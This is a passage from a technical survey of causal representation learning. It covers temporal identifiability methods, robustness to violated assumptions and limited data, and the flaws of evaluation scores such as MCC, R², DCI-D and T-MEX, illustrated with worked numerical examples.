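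The greater freedom also allows false solutions. In a model that permits influences over time, the −0.2 in the lamp and fan example counts as a causal effect. The noise terms of U₁ and U₂ are still independent, so the rotated coordinates now fit. Yao and colleagues prove that this happens whenever independent normal noise is added to any function of the past. Once the variables are rescaled so that all the noise terms have the same variance, every rotation fits. The past determines where the cloud of possible next states is centred, but the cloud is always round and stays round when rotated. The iVAE has the same limitation when only the means of normal variables change.

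TDRL's theorem shows what the past must do instead. Let η_k be the log density of the present variable z_k given the past, and let ẑ be another set of variables that fits the data. The coordinates of ẑ must also be independent given the past, so the mixed derivative of their log density with respect to any two of them, ẑ_i and ẑ_j, is zero. Differentiating once more, with respect to a past variable z′_l, removes the term that comes from the change of variables, since this term does not depend on the past. The remaining equation is

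Σ_k [a_kl · (∂z_k/∂ẑ_i)(∂z_k/∂ẑ_j) + b_kl · ∂²z_k/∂ẑ_i∂ẑ_j] = 0,

with a_kl = ∂³η_k/∂z_k²∂z′_l and b_kl = ∂²η_k/∂z_k∂z′_l. The b's describe how the past changes the slope of the log density, and the a's how it changes the curvature. They vary with the past, while the derivatives they multiply do not. For n variables there are 2n such vectors of functions. If they are linearly independent, the sum can be zero for every past only if all the products (∂z_k/∂ẑ_i)(∂z_k/∂ẑ_j) are zero. No true variable then depends on two learned coordinates, which is component-wise recovery. With additive normal noise the curvature is constant and all the a's are zero, so the equation says nothing about these products.

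The condition can hold if the amount of noise depends on the past. Suppose the lamp flickers more after a bright frame, so its noise variance rises from 1 to 4 while the fan's stays at 1. U₁ and U₂ are then uncorrelated after a dim frame but correlated after a bright one, so the past separates the variables as a second environment would.

Non-normal noise can also help. Two results for linear transitions assume noise with a density proportional to exp(−λ|ε|^α), which is normal if α = 2. A LEAP theorem covers α below 2, which gives heavier tails than normal, and requires a full-rank transition matrix. A TDRL result covers α above 2, except 3. Another LEAP theorem covers nonlinear transitions but requires 2n + 1 labelled regimes with sufficiently different noise distributions.

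In a simulation with state-dependent noise, TDRL reached an MCC of 0.95, compared with 0.52 for PCL. It also recovered the cart's position and the pole's angle from simulated videos of a cart balancing a pole, using 12 labelled segments that differed in gravity and in the action taken. On motion-capture recordings of one person walking, it found three variables that Yao and colleagues interpret as rotations of the body, but there were no true values to compare them with.

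### Actions in the sequence

Recorded actions can separate the variables even when the noise is normally distributed. *CITRIS* (2022), by Lippe and colleagues, uses sequences in which each step has a list of zeros and ones showing which variables someone intervened on. The interventions may be soft. Given the previous frame, the lamp's brightness depends on its own entry in the list but not on the fan's. A rotated coordinate mixes both variables, so it depends on both entries. CITRIS therefore divides the learned coordinates into groups that each depend on one entry. A group may have several coordinates, such as the three that describe an object's position.

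The lists must distinguish the variables from one another. If one switch always changes the lamp and the fan together, their entries are always equal, so the lists cannot separate them. CITRIS also assumes that each step depends only on the previous one, and that the rules governing this dependence stay the same. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), CITRIS failed to recover the known factors of the optical experiment.

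BISCUIT (Lippe and colleagues, 2023) does not require the targets to be known. The data may record, for example, how a robot arm moves but not which objects it affects. Each variable must have exactly two modes of behaviour, such as touched and untouched. Suppose that a touch raises the mean brightness by 1 or the mean fan speed by 1, and that the arm sometimes touches both. The mean of the rotated coordinate U₁ then rises by 0, 0.71 or 1.41, so U₁ has three modes and does not meet this requirement. According to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), each variable also needs its own pattern of interactions, which takes at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2 different actions for n variables, or six for 16 variables.

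### Causes that act between frames

All these methods, like the theorems on mechanism sparsity, assume that latent variables do not influence one another within a time step. Yao and colleagues call this assumption TDRL's basic limitation. It is reasonable if the camera records at least as fast as the causes act, but usually fails if the camera is much slower.

Suppose that a lamp warms a thermometer well before the next frame, so that

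temperature = 0.5 · (previous temperature) + 0.6 · (current brightness) + noise.

Now define a false variable W as the temperature minus 0.6 times the current brightness. W equals half the previous temperature plus noise, so it is independent of the current brightness once the past is given. In terms of the false variables,

W = 0.5 · (previous W) + 0.3 · (previous brightness) + noise.

Because brightness and W meet the requirement of no instantaneous effects and the temperature does not, a method that enforces the requirement will return W instead of the temperature, together with a delayed effect of brightness that does not exist in this form. The false model fits perfectly, so no test on the same data can expose it, although Yao and colleagues describe their assumptions as generally testable. The violation would be easier to detect if the strength of the lamp's effect depended on the past,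 because subtracting a fixed multiple of the brightness would no longer remove the effect.

iCITRIS, a later version of CITRIS, allows instantaneous effects but requires perfect interventions, as the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains. It needs them for the same reason as in data without a time order. A thermostat makes the temperature, but not W, independent of the current brightness, while the data from a soft intervention may fit both models.

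*On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence* (2024) proposes IDOL, which needs no interventions and instead assumes that the influences among the variables are sparse, both within a time step and between steps. In simulations with instantaneous effects, IDOL had a higher MCC than TDRL and iCITRIS. TDRL found none of the instantaneous links, while iCITRIS was at a disadvantage because it did not have the accurate intervention labels it was designed for. Sparsity does not distinguish the true model from the model with W in the lamp example, because both have three connections, counting each variable's effect on itself.

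### Drift and hidden causes

An analyst has to know whether a recording is *stationary*, meaning that its statistical properties stay the same over time. Time-contrastive learning needs these properties to change, while PCL and the basic version of TDRL need them to stay the same. If people use both the lamp and the fan more during the day, for example, brightness in one frame helps predict the fan's speed in the next, because neighbouring frames come from the same time of day. The log ratio that PCL learns is then no longer a sum with one term per variable. TDRL can use such changes if day and night are labelled. *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning under Unknown Nonstationarity* (2023) extends the approach to unlabelled changes of regime.

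Time of day is a hidden common cause in this example, and order in time does not remove such causes. If the mains voltage fluctuates from frame to frame and affects the lamp and the fan at once, their noise terms are dependent, so the true variables fail the test of independence given the past. If the voltage drifts slowly, the lamp's past brightness carries information about the voltage and so helps predict the fan's speed. The learner will then draw an arrow from the lamp to the fan. LEAP and TDRL therefore infer the causal graph from the recovered variables only by assuming there are no hidden common causes.

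### How objects move in natural video

We usually don't know whether real latent variables change over time in the assumed way, because nobody observes them. In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) instead measured how an object's area and the horizontal and vertical position of its centre change between video frames. They calculated these from outlines that annotators had already drawn around objects in large collections of video.

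They used two datasets. YouTube-VOS has outlines of many kinds of objects in 2,883 YouTube videos, at six frames per second. KITTI-MOTS has outlines of pedestrians in footage filmed partly from a moving car, with frames 0.05 seconds apart on average. They fitted each set of changes Δ with a density proportional to exp(−λ|Δ|^α), the same family as in the theorem for LEAP.

| Dataset | Pairs of frames | α for area | α for horizontal position | α for vertical position |
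|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VOS | 234,652 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| KITTI-MOTS | 82,506 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

All six values are far below 2, the value for a normal distribution, and below 1, the value for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and fairly heavy tails. With α = 0.5, about 28% of changes are smaller than a tenth of the standard deviation, compared with 8% for a normal distribution, and about 1% are larger than four standard deviations, compared with 0.006%. So objects in these videos mostly move very little and occasionally jump.

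Klindt and colleagues prove that such changes can identify the latent variables. If an object moves 2 units to the right and not at all vertically, the same movement has size 1.41 along each axis in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees. Leaving out a constant, a model with α = 0.5 gives this movement a log density of −λ · √2 ≈ −1.41λ in the original coordinates and −λ · 2√1.41 ≈ −2.38λ in the rotated ones. The rotated model therefore gives a common kind of movement too low a density. With α = 2, the log density is −4λ in both, so the rotation makes no difference. The theorem guarantees recovery up to order and sign if α is below 2, the variables are normally distributed at any one moment, and the model has the right α and λ.

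According to Klindt and colleagues, PCL's proof covers this family only if α is above 1, so it would not apply to movements with the measured values. LEAP's linear theorem allows any α below 2.

To test the idea, Klindt and colleagues built SlowVAE, a variational autoencoder designed for such changes, although they set α to 1 for convenience. On pairs of pedestrian outlines 0.15 seconds apart on average, it reached an MCC of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for an earlier method by Locatello and colleagues and 0.59 for PCL. On drawings of simple shapes that moved like the objects on YouTube, it did no better than PCL, with an MCC of 0.49 against 0.52. Klindt and colleagues suggest that the MCC may be a poor measure there, because the shapes also differ in category and angle.

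The theorem also requires the latent variables to change independently, but the measurements show that they don't. A person who walks towards the camera looks larger and usually also shifts in the picture. To test whether this dependence matters, Klindt and colleagues shuffled the movements so that each variable's changes came from a different video, for example horizontal movement from one and vertical movement from another. SlowVAE did not do clearly better on the shuffled data, and on one version of the data it did slightly worse. Dependence therefore did little harm in this test, but the theorem does not explain why.

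Independence matters because small α values for each coordinate do not by themselves rule out a rotation. If an object usually stays still and sometimes jumps in a random direction, its changes have a sharp peak and heavy tails along the horizontal, the vertical and every diagonal. The histograms of the separate coordinates would look much like the measured ones, but nothing would distinguish the true axes from rotated ones. The fits also pool thousands of objects, so part of the pattern may come from differences between them. A mixture of slow and fast objects can produce a peak and heavy tails even if each object's own changes are normally distributed.

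The measurements also do not support the assumption that an image determines the state behind it. An outline is a flat projection, so a small object nearby can look the same as a large one far away. If a pedestrian walks behind a parked car, the visible area shrinks and its centre moves, although the person has not changed size. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion may make the mixing function impossible to invert. Their data leave out many of the worst cases, because they dropped pairs in which the object was missing from one frame, as well as pedestrian outlines under 30 pixels, which were too distant or hidden to recognise.

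Earlier frames could supply some of what a single frame lacks. A photograph of a swinging pole does not show its speed, but two earlier positions do, and TDRL used two past frames in the cart experiment. A person hidden behind a car is a harder case, because TDRL's encoder estimates the present state from the present frame alone and cannot use where the person was a moment ago.

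## What happens when an assumption is only nearly true or the data are limited?

The measurements of natural video fit some of the theorems' assumptions only roughly, and most real data probably do no better. Identifiability theorems, however, apply only to models that exactly meet their conditions and match the distribution of the observations. They therefore don't establish whether a small violation causes a small error or a complete failure, how many observations it takes to tell the true model from a false one, or whether training can find the true model. Researchers have begun to study these questions, mostly in settings simpler than the causal ones above.

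### Mixing functions that nearly belong to a class

*Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) studies mixing functions that fall slightly outside the class a theorem covers. It starts from *local isometries*, functions that preserve small distances. A camera can be a local isometry only if equal small steps in a lamp's brightness always change the photograph by the same amount, which fails if bright scenes saturate the sensor. If the mixing is exactly a local isometry and the latent variables are independent and non-normal, an earlier theorem guarantees that the variables can be recovered up to order and sign.

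At every latent state, the derivative of a local isometry is a rotation, apart from a possible reflection. Buchholz and Schölkopf define a quantity Θ that measures how far the derivatives of the mixing function and its inverse are from the nearest rotation, accumulated over all states. For small Θ, they prove that one can recover the variables with

MCC ≥ 1 − C·Θ².

Halving Θ therefore cuts the largest possible shortfall in the MCC to a quarter. The constant C depends on the latent distribution and the number of variables, but the theorem gives no numerical value for it, so a user can't turn the bound into a practical tolerance, such as an acceptable percentage of distortion.

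The first part of the proof uses a result from elasticity theory. If a deformation nearly rotates every small piece of an elastic sheet, it rotates all the pieces by nearly the same angle, because neighbouring pieces are attached. The mixing is therefore close to linear in suitable coordinates for the observations. The second part of the proof shows that linear ICA still works approximately when the mixing has a small nonlinear remainder.

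The guarantee applies only to the most nearly isometric representation that fits the data. Others may fit equally well and be completely wrong. Buchholz and Schölkopf note that finding the right one is a difficult optimisation problem. The second part also requires independent latent variables. Buchholz and Schölkopf suggest combining the first part with theorems for linearly mixed causal variables, but those theorems would also have to tolerate the nonlinear remainder, and they prove such tolerance only for ICA.

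Some other classes of mixing function do not allow a bound of this kind. Polynomials of unlimited degree can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. A polynomial can therefore be so close to a false solution that the two are hard to tell apart from the data. Piecewise linear functions have the same problem.

Buchholz and Schölkopf illustrated this with two normal latent variables and a piecewise linear mixing function that approximately rotates each point about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. An exact map of this kind leaves the normal distribution unchanged. In theory, piecewise linear mixing makes the latent variables identifiable here up to a linear map. But when they started a VAE at the true mixing function and its inverse, training moved it to a simple rotation or reflection of the observations, so the learned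 variables were still twisted relative to the true ones.

Noise can violate an assumption too. In a chest X-ray, how deeply the patient breathes in affects many parts of the image and may depend on the lung disease. Parts of the image can then remain dependent even among patients in the same disease state, although several theorems require them to be independent. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that exact block recovery is still possible if the departure from independence is below a threshold. Above the threshold, the paper proves that the error is at most a multiple of the departure. This multiple is larger if working backwards from observations to latent variables magnifies errors. The threshold and the bound both depend on the distribution of the observations given the latent variables, and nobody can measure that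 distribution directly. Approximate recovery of individual variables is still an open problem in this setting.

### Models that fit almost equally well

No model trained on finite data matches the true distribution exactly, so it matters whether a nearly perfect fit gives nearly the right variables. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, show that this depends on how one measures closeness. They study models, such as image classifiers and language models, that choose among labels. Each model turns an input x into a vector f(x), gives each label y a vector g(y), and makes the label's probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). If two of these models always give the same probabilities, and their vectors vary in enough directions, their representations are the same up to an invertible linear map.

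The usual measure of closeness between two models' distributions is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average log ratio of their probabilities, weighted by the first model's. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this divergence can be arbitrarily small while the models' representations are far from linearly related.

Two models can give nearly the same probabilities but have very different representations. For example, suppose one model's label vectors lie around a circle, and each image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its label's. A second model has the labels in a different order around the circle, with each group of images moved along with its label. Both models give the highest probability to the same label, but they disagree about which label comes second. Lengthening all the label vectors makes both models more confident and shrinks the probabilities of all the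 other labels towards zero, so the KL divergence between the models shrinks too. The image vectors don't change, so the two representations are as different as before. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a correlation measure that equals 1 for linearly equivalent representations never rose above 0.001.

Something similar happened when Nielsen and colleagues trained the same network twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation measure for their representations was only 0.55. This example shows that equally good performance does not ensure similar representations. It does not test the theorem's case of nearly identical distributions,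 because the KL divergence between the two networks' distributions was about 1.1.

Closeness does carry over to the representations under a different measure, the *log-likelihood variance distance*. It measures how much the differences between two models' log probabilities, after rescaling, vary across inputs and labels. If one model gives a label a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, the disagreement affects this distance but hardly changes the KL divergence. If the distance is at most ε and the representation has M dimensions, the dissimilarity between representations is at most 2Mε. Dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, so with two dimensions the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.25. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 models was about 1.55, too large for the bound to be informative. Nielsen and colleagues conjecture that a tighter bound exists.

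Time-contrastive learning also trains a classifier of this form, with time segments as labels, so a low classification loss does not guarantee that the method has nearly found the sources. But the circle construction needs very confident predictions, so it does not apply directly when the segments overlap too much for the classifier to make them.

Training runs can agree with one another without recovering the true variables. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, call agreement between runs *statistical* identifiability and agreement with the true variables *structural* identifiability. They prove that if two optimally trained models give the same outputs, their encoders differ by at most a fixed tolerance after a rotation, reflection or shift. If the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at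 most 1 + L, the tolerance is proportional to √(2L + L²). When L is small, reducing it a hundredfold therefore reduces the tolerance only about tenfold. To prove agreement with the true variables, they also assume perfect reconstruction and a similar limit on distortion in the real mixing function.

A model may be useful even if it is not exactly identifiable. Cui and Xu (2026) prove in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* that exact identifiability fails almost everywhere when the latent distribution must also be learned. But the remaining ambiguity is small, and they show that consistent estimation is still possible with many observed variables.

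### Two environments that barely differ

Sufficient variability usually means that some matrix is invertible. With finite data, how close that matrix is to being singular also matters.

Suppose a lamp's brightness Z₁ and a fan's speed Z₂ are independent and normal with mean zero. Both have variance 1 in a baseline environment and 1/2 in environment A. In environment B, brightness again has variance 1/2, but fan speed has variance 1/2.1, or about 0.476. As in the iVAE's proof, we compare the log density in each environment with the baseline. After removing constants and multiplying by −2, this gives

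r_A = Z₁² + Z₂²,

r_B = Z₁² + 1.1·Z₂².

The coefficient matrix, [[1, 1], [1, 1.1]], is invertible, so the theorem's condition holds. Solving the equations gives Z₂² = 10·(r_B − r_A), so any error in r_B − r_A produces an error ten times as large in Z₂².

Suppose the learner knows the coefficients and estimates r_A and r_B with independent errors of typical size 0.05. The error in Z₂² is then about 10 · √2 · 0.05 ≈ 0.71, while Z₂² averages only 1 in the baseline environment. The table shows how this error depends on the difference between A and B. The last column assumes that errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations.

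| Variance of fan speed in B (0.5 in A) | Typical error in Z₂² | Relative amount of data needed for equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 0.476 | 0.71 | 100 |
| 0.498 | 7.1 | 10,000 |

*On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Lyu and Fu, 2022) derives an error bound from the smallest singular value of such a matrix, which is the smallest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. In the example with variance 0.476, this value is about 0.05, so inverting the matrix can magnify an error about 20-fold.

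More data reduce only the sampling error. If the camera's exposure differs slightly between A and B, the resulting error remains however many photographs one takes, and inverting the matrix magnifies it too. Wrong labels can do more damage than weak variation. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated scenes, tested a method that relies on differences between environments. The method's performance fell slightly when the images came from one scene instead of four. With wrong scene labels, its R² was −6.77, which is much worse than always predicting the average.

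### Detecting a weak intervention

Many methods that use interventions count how many directions a change involves. Sampling noise makes this difficult because an estimated matrix appears to change a little in every direction. *Sample Complexity of Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Acartürk, Varıcı and colleagues, 2024) gave the first analysis of how much data such methods need. It assumes linear mixing and one soft intervention per variable, but allows any latent causal model.

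For each intervention, their algorithm estimates the change in the score (the gradient of the log density) and averages the products of each pair of its entries to form a matrix. The rank of this matrix is the number of directions in which the score changes. When the estimates are noisy, the algorithm estimates the rank by counting the eigenvalues above a threshold, which must be higher than the noise but lower than the smallest true nonzero eigenvalue.

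Weak changes are hard to detect, as the earlier example of a fan that halves the lamp's warming effect shows. If brightness and temperature were observed directly, the fan would change the score by (0.75z₁ − 0.5z₂, −0.5z₁), and the matrix would have eigenvalues of 0.41 and 0.15. A weaker fan that reduces the warming effect by 5% would give eigenvalues of 0.006 and 0.001. Because the matrix contains products of changes, a change one-tenth as strong produces eigenvalues roughly a hundred times smaller. If the threshold has to be 0.002 to exclude noise, the learner will count one direction instead of two and wrongly classify temperature as having no causes.

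In simulations with three, five and ten latent variables, Acartürk and colleagues found that the smallest relevant eigenvalue fell exponentially as the number of variables grew. They prove that a sample size of order ((1/ε)·log(1/δ))⁴ is enough to keep the error in the variables below ε with probability 1 − δ. For soft interventions, this error excludes the remaining mixing of each variable with its direct causes. Halving ε multiplies this sample size by 16. They do not prove that this much data is necessary, so a better method might need less.

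Lee and colleagues prove a faster rate, at which halving the error takes only about four times as much data. But they make the stricter assumptions described earlier, including linear causal relations. To guarantee the correct graph, they also require every causal effect to exceed a minimum strength, which falls as the sample grows. This minimum is proportional to the cube of the ratio between the observations' largest variance in any direction and their smallest nonzero variance. If that ratio is 10, the minimum is 1,000 times as high as it would be if all the nonzero variances were equal.

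### When training stops elsewhere

Lee and colleagues' estimator is a fixed sequence of matrix calculations, whereas a neural network may stop at a poor solution, as Buchholz and colleagues' did when the interventions changed only the variances. More data may not help in such cases. In *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Jiang (2026) derives a rate at which ten times as much data should cut the error by about 68%. In the best reported scaling experiment with gradient descent, the fitted trend implies a cut of only about 0.3%.

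If an assumption is wrong, finding the best-fitting solution can also make the answer less accurate. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) considers linear mixtures of sources that are not fully independent, although the average of one does not depend on the value of another. If a method assumes full independence, the true sources can still be a local optimum while the global optimum is elsewhere, so a better optimiser could miss the true sources where a weaker one would find them.

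In *Position*, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) argue that identifiability theory needs to account for training. They focus on self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from tasks constructed from unlabelled data. Existing theorems describe the global optimum, usually with infinite data, so they cannot explain why the starting values matter or why some methods learn faster than others. Even when the training loss is very close to its minimum, small differences in loss may correspond to qualitatively different models.

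Researchers have called for a "Singular Identifiability Theory" that would cover training dynamics, finite and varied data, and the choice of network and optimiser. The name is an umbrella term for a theory that does not yet exist. Among other things, they want it to explain why networks sometimes learn latent variables that no theorem guarantees they will recover.

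## Do the usual scores show that the true variables were recovered?

The MCC and R² values quoted so far come from experiments in which researchers know the true variables. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues show that both scores, and a family of scores called DCI, can be high when recovery has failed or low when it has succeeded. They reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA published between 2020 and 2025, of which 25 relied on the MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI. The MCC and R² are still in use in late 2026, for example in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026).

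### How the scores work

The MCC averages the correlations between true variables and learned coordinates after the best one-to-one matching. With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, a value of exactly 1 means each coordinate is a linear function of one variable. Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of values, so it also gives 1 if a coordinate is the cube of a variable, for example. Spearman therefore suits theorems that guarantee recovery of each variable up to any invertible function.

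Researchers compute R² by predicting the true variables from the learned coordinates with a regression and scoring the predictions on new data. Linear regression tests for affine recovery, and nonlinear regression tests for block recovery. Neither can confirm component-wise recovery, because a regression that uses all the coordinates can undo the mixing of variables among them.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Its disentanglement score, *DCI-D*, also requires a predictor for each true variable, but it measures how much each prediction relies on each coordinate. Let p_ij be the share of coordinate i's total importance that goes to variable j. With d variables, the coordinate's score is

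D_i = 1 + (Σ_j p_ij · log p_ij) / log d,

and DCI-D is the average of these scores, weighted by importance. A coordinate that matters for one variable alone scores 1, and one that matters equally for all of them scores 0. With two variables, a coordinate whose importance is split 90% to 10% scores only 0.53.

DCI-D alone does not show that the true variables were recovered. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains that component-wise recovery also requires perfect completeness (each variable depends on a single coordinate) and perfect informativeness (the predictions are accurate).

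### Correlated variables distort the MCC

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on encoders they defined with formulas instead of training, so any wrong result came from the score itself. Most tests used five true variables and 1,000 samples.

Suppose that brightness Z₁ and temperature Z₂ each have variance 1 and that their correlation is ρ. An encoder returns

Ẑ₁ = Z₁ + 0.5·Z₂,  Ẑ₂ = 0.5·Z₁ + Z₂.

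The formula that Joshi and colleagues derive for such mixtures gives

MCC = (1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ).

The score is 0.89 if the variables are uncorrelated, 0.94 if ρ is 0.5, and 0.99 if ρ is 0.9. The encoder is the same in all three cases, and changing Ẑ₁ always changes a mixture of brightness and temperature. In the experiments, the MCC of an entangled encoder rose as high as 0.97. The latent variables in causal representation learning are usually correlated because they influence one another.

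Correlation between the true variables can also lower the MCC. For an encoder that returns the sum and the difference of the two variables, the MCC is 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 0.60 when ρ is 0.9. MCCs from two datasets are therefore hard to compare unless the true variables are similarly correlated in both.

R² is 1 for both encoders at any correlation below 1, which is the correct score for affine recovery. DCI-D drops to nearly zero even for moderate mixing, so it barely distinguishes an encoder that keeps all the information from one that keeps none.

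Correlation makes R² misleading when researchers use it to show that a coordinate excludes a variable. If the correlation ρ between brightness and temperature is 0.9, a perfect copy of brightness predicts temperature with an R² of 0.81, although it contains nothing about temperature beyond what brightness implies. The style variables in von Kügelgen and colleagues' two-view simulation reached an R² of 0.80 in the same way.

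### Missing and redundant variables

Joshi and colleagues use an electric circuit to explain a different problem. A current I flows through a resistor with resistance R, at temperature T and voltage V. Resistance depends on temperature, R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)), and Ohm's law gives V = IR. Instruments can measure all four quantities, but only two can vary freely. An encoder that returns only T and I therefore loses no information, but one that returns only T and R loses the current.

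Joshi and colleagues average the MCC only over variables that have a partner, so both encoders score 1. An encoder that keeps one of ten independent variables and drops the other nine would also score 1. Dividing by the number of true variables would show the loss, but it would also lower the harmless encoder's score to 0.5.

R² handles this better. With ten independent variables, it falls roughly in proportion to the number dropped. If one variable is the cube of another, dropping it leaves R² near 1 because the regression can compute it from the other. But when a variable depended jointly on two others, as voltage (V) depends on current (I) and resistance (R), dropping it lowered R² as though information had been lost. A flexible enough regression could in principle compute V from I and R, so a low R² may reflect a weak regression rather than a bad encoder.

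Joshi and colleagues prove that DCI-D approaches 1 however many independent variables are missing, because variables that no coordinate predicts get no weight. But one of their plots shows it falling steadily. This discrepancy may come from the software, since some programs scale the importances to sum to 1 for every variable, even an unpredictable one. DCI-D can also be too low for a perfect encoder. In the circuit, the coordinate for temperature also predicts resistance, so its importance is split between the two variables.

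### Surplus coordinates

Researchers often don't know the number of true variables and give the encoder more coordinates than it needs. Joshi and colleagues tested an encoder whose coordinates were all linear mixtures of five independent variables. Its DCI-D score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per variable to about 0.80 with ten, although every coordinate was still a mixture. This is probably because, among many random mixtures, a few happen to lie close to a single variable, and the predictors rely on those.

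The MCC instead understates recovery when several coordinates together represent one variable. For example, an encoder might represent the angle of a wheel by its sine and cosine. Together they determine the angle, but neither correlates perfectly with it, and the MCC uses only one of them. For encoders of this type, the MCC fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per variable to 0.65 with ten, even though every variable was fully recoverable.

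### Noise can score well

An encoder that returns random numbers should score zero. In one test, Joshi and colleagues found that such an encoder had an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many coordinates as samples. This happens because the MCC is calculated from the best match, and among many random coordinates some will match by chance.

To see how large this effect is, suppose there are m random coordinates and n samples. The measured correlation between a coordinate and a true variable is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n. The chance that its size exceeds t is roughly exp(−n·t²/2), so on average about m·exp(−n·t²/2) of the coordinates exceed t. This number is 1 at

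t = √(2 log m / n),

which is therefore the typical size of the largest correlation. Each variable needs a different coordinate, so the second variable has m − 1 to choose from, the third m − 2, and so on. If m is much larger than the number of variables, this hardly matters, and the average over all variables is also about √(2 log m / n).

| Coordinates (m) | Samples (n) | m/n | Approximate MCC of noise |
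|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 4,096 | 400 | 10 | 0.20 |

Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting the MCC if m/n exceeds 0.1. As the table shows, this ratio is only a rough guide, because the floor depends much more on the number of samples than on the number of coordinates. The formula also underestimates the floor in small samples. For a ratio of 0.5, the paper lists a floor of 0.48, which corresponds to ten coordinates and 20 samples, but the observed value is 0.83. Running random encoders with the same m and n is safer than relying on the formula.

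Score inflation caused by scarce samples disappears with enough data, unlike the errors from correlated, missing or surplus variables, which are forms of misspecification. Scarce samples moderately inflate DCI-D, but R² stays close to zero for noise because the regression is tested on new samples.

### Learned coordinates as measurements

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The third pillar of causal analysis?*, propose to treat each learned coordinate as a measurement of the causal variables, much as a thermometer reading is a measurement of temperature. A *measurement model* states which true variables each coordinate should depend on. It can come from an identifiability theorem or from the needs of a particular analysis. Their score, *T-MEX* (test-based measurement exclusivity), counts how often the data disagree with this model:

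1. Make a table with a 1 wherever a coordinate should depend on a variable and a 0 everywhere else.
2. For each coordinate and each variable, test whether the two are independent once all the other true variables are given.
3. Make a second table with a 1 wherever the test rejects independence.
4. Count the entries that differ between the tables. A perfect match scores 0.

Conditioning on the other variables deals with the correlation problem. A pure brightness coordinate is correlated with temperature, but it adds no information about temperature once the brightness is known. The mixture Z₁ + 0.5·Z₂ still varies with temperature when the brightness is fixed, so a good test will detect the mixing.

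Yao and colleagues tried the score on a simulation with five variables, in which Z₁ affects both Z₄ and Z₅. To estimate the effect of Z₄ on Z₅, an analyst has to adjust for Z₁, which is observed only through a mixing function. The researchers compared three encoders meant to return Z₁ alone: one trained for about 50,000 steps, one trained for 51 steps, and a version of the first with small amounts of Z₂ and Z₃ added to its output.

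| Encoder | T-MEX | R² for Z₁ | R² for Z₂ | R² for Z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Contaminated | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The contaminated encoder looks good by R², since it predicts Z₁ well and the other two variables less well than the fully trained encoder does. But it has the worst T-MEX score, and the error in the estimated effect rose with T-MEX. The fully trained encoder scores 0.12, close to the 0.1 or so that even a perfect encoder would score on average, because two variables should have no influence and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate. With 50 variables and 50 coordinates there would be about 120 false alarms, so Yao and colleagues recommend correcting for the number of tests.

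The T-MEX score depends on which statistical test is used to compute it. The barely trained encoder scored 1.18 with the main test, 0.80 with a test based on random forests, and 0.16 with a kernel-based test. The last score makes it look almost as good as the fully trained encoder. Adding independent noise to exact copies of the true variables raised the score from 0.01 to 0.39, although in theory it should have no effect. T-MEX also counts violations without measuring their size, so a tiny contamination counts as much as a large one if there is enough data to detect it.

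Redundant variables cause another problem. In the circuit, temperature determines resistance, so no test can show that a coordinate depends on resistance as well as temperature. Joshi and colleagues rate T-MEX as failing their requirements for both missing variables and extra coordinates.

The main practical limit of T-MEX is that, like MCC, R² and DCI-D, it requires samples of the true variables. None of these scores can therefore be computed for a gene-expression dataset whose latent variables are unobserved.

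### Component-wise recovery may not be enough

The measurement view also helps an analyst decide which kind of recovery they need. Yao and colleagues call a representation *causally valid* for a calculation if replacing the true variables with the learned ones doesn't change the result. An analyst who only adjusts for a common cause can use any invertible function of it, provided the adjustment is flexible enough. If there are several common causes, they can stay mixed in a block.

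If the cause or the effect is latent, rescaling it can change the estimated effect. Suppose brightness raises temperature by 0.6 per unit, and an encoder returns twice the brightness and five times the temperature. The MCC is 1, but the estimated effect is 0.6 · 5/2 = 1.5. The analyst needs outside information about the units to correct the estimate.

### Reconstruction, accuracy and a correct graph

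In many datasets the true variables are unknown, so researchers may judge models by other signs of quality. Good reconstruction is the weakest of these, because a model whose latent variables mix up the true ones can reproduce the images just as well. In Locatello and colleagues' experiment, reconstruction error did not identify the good runs.

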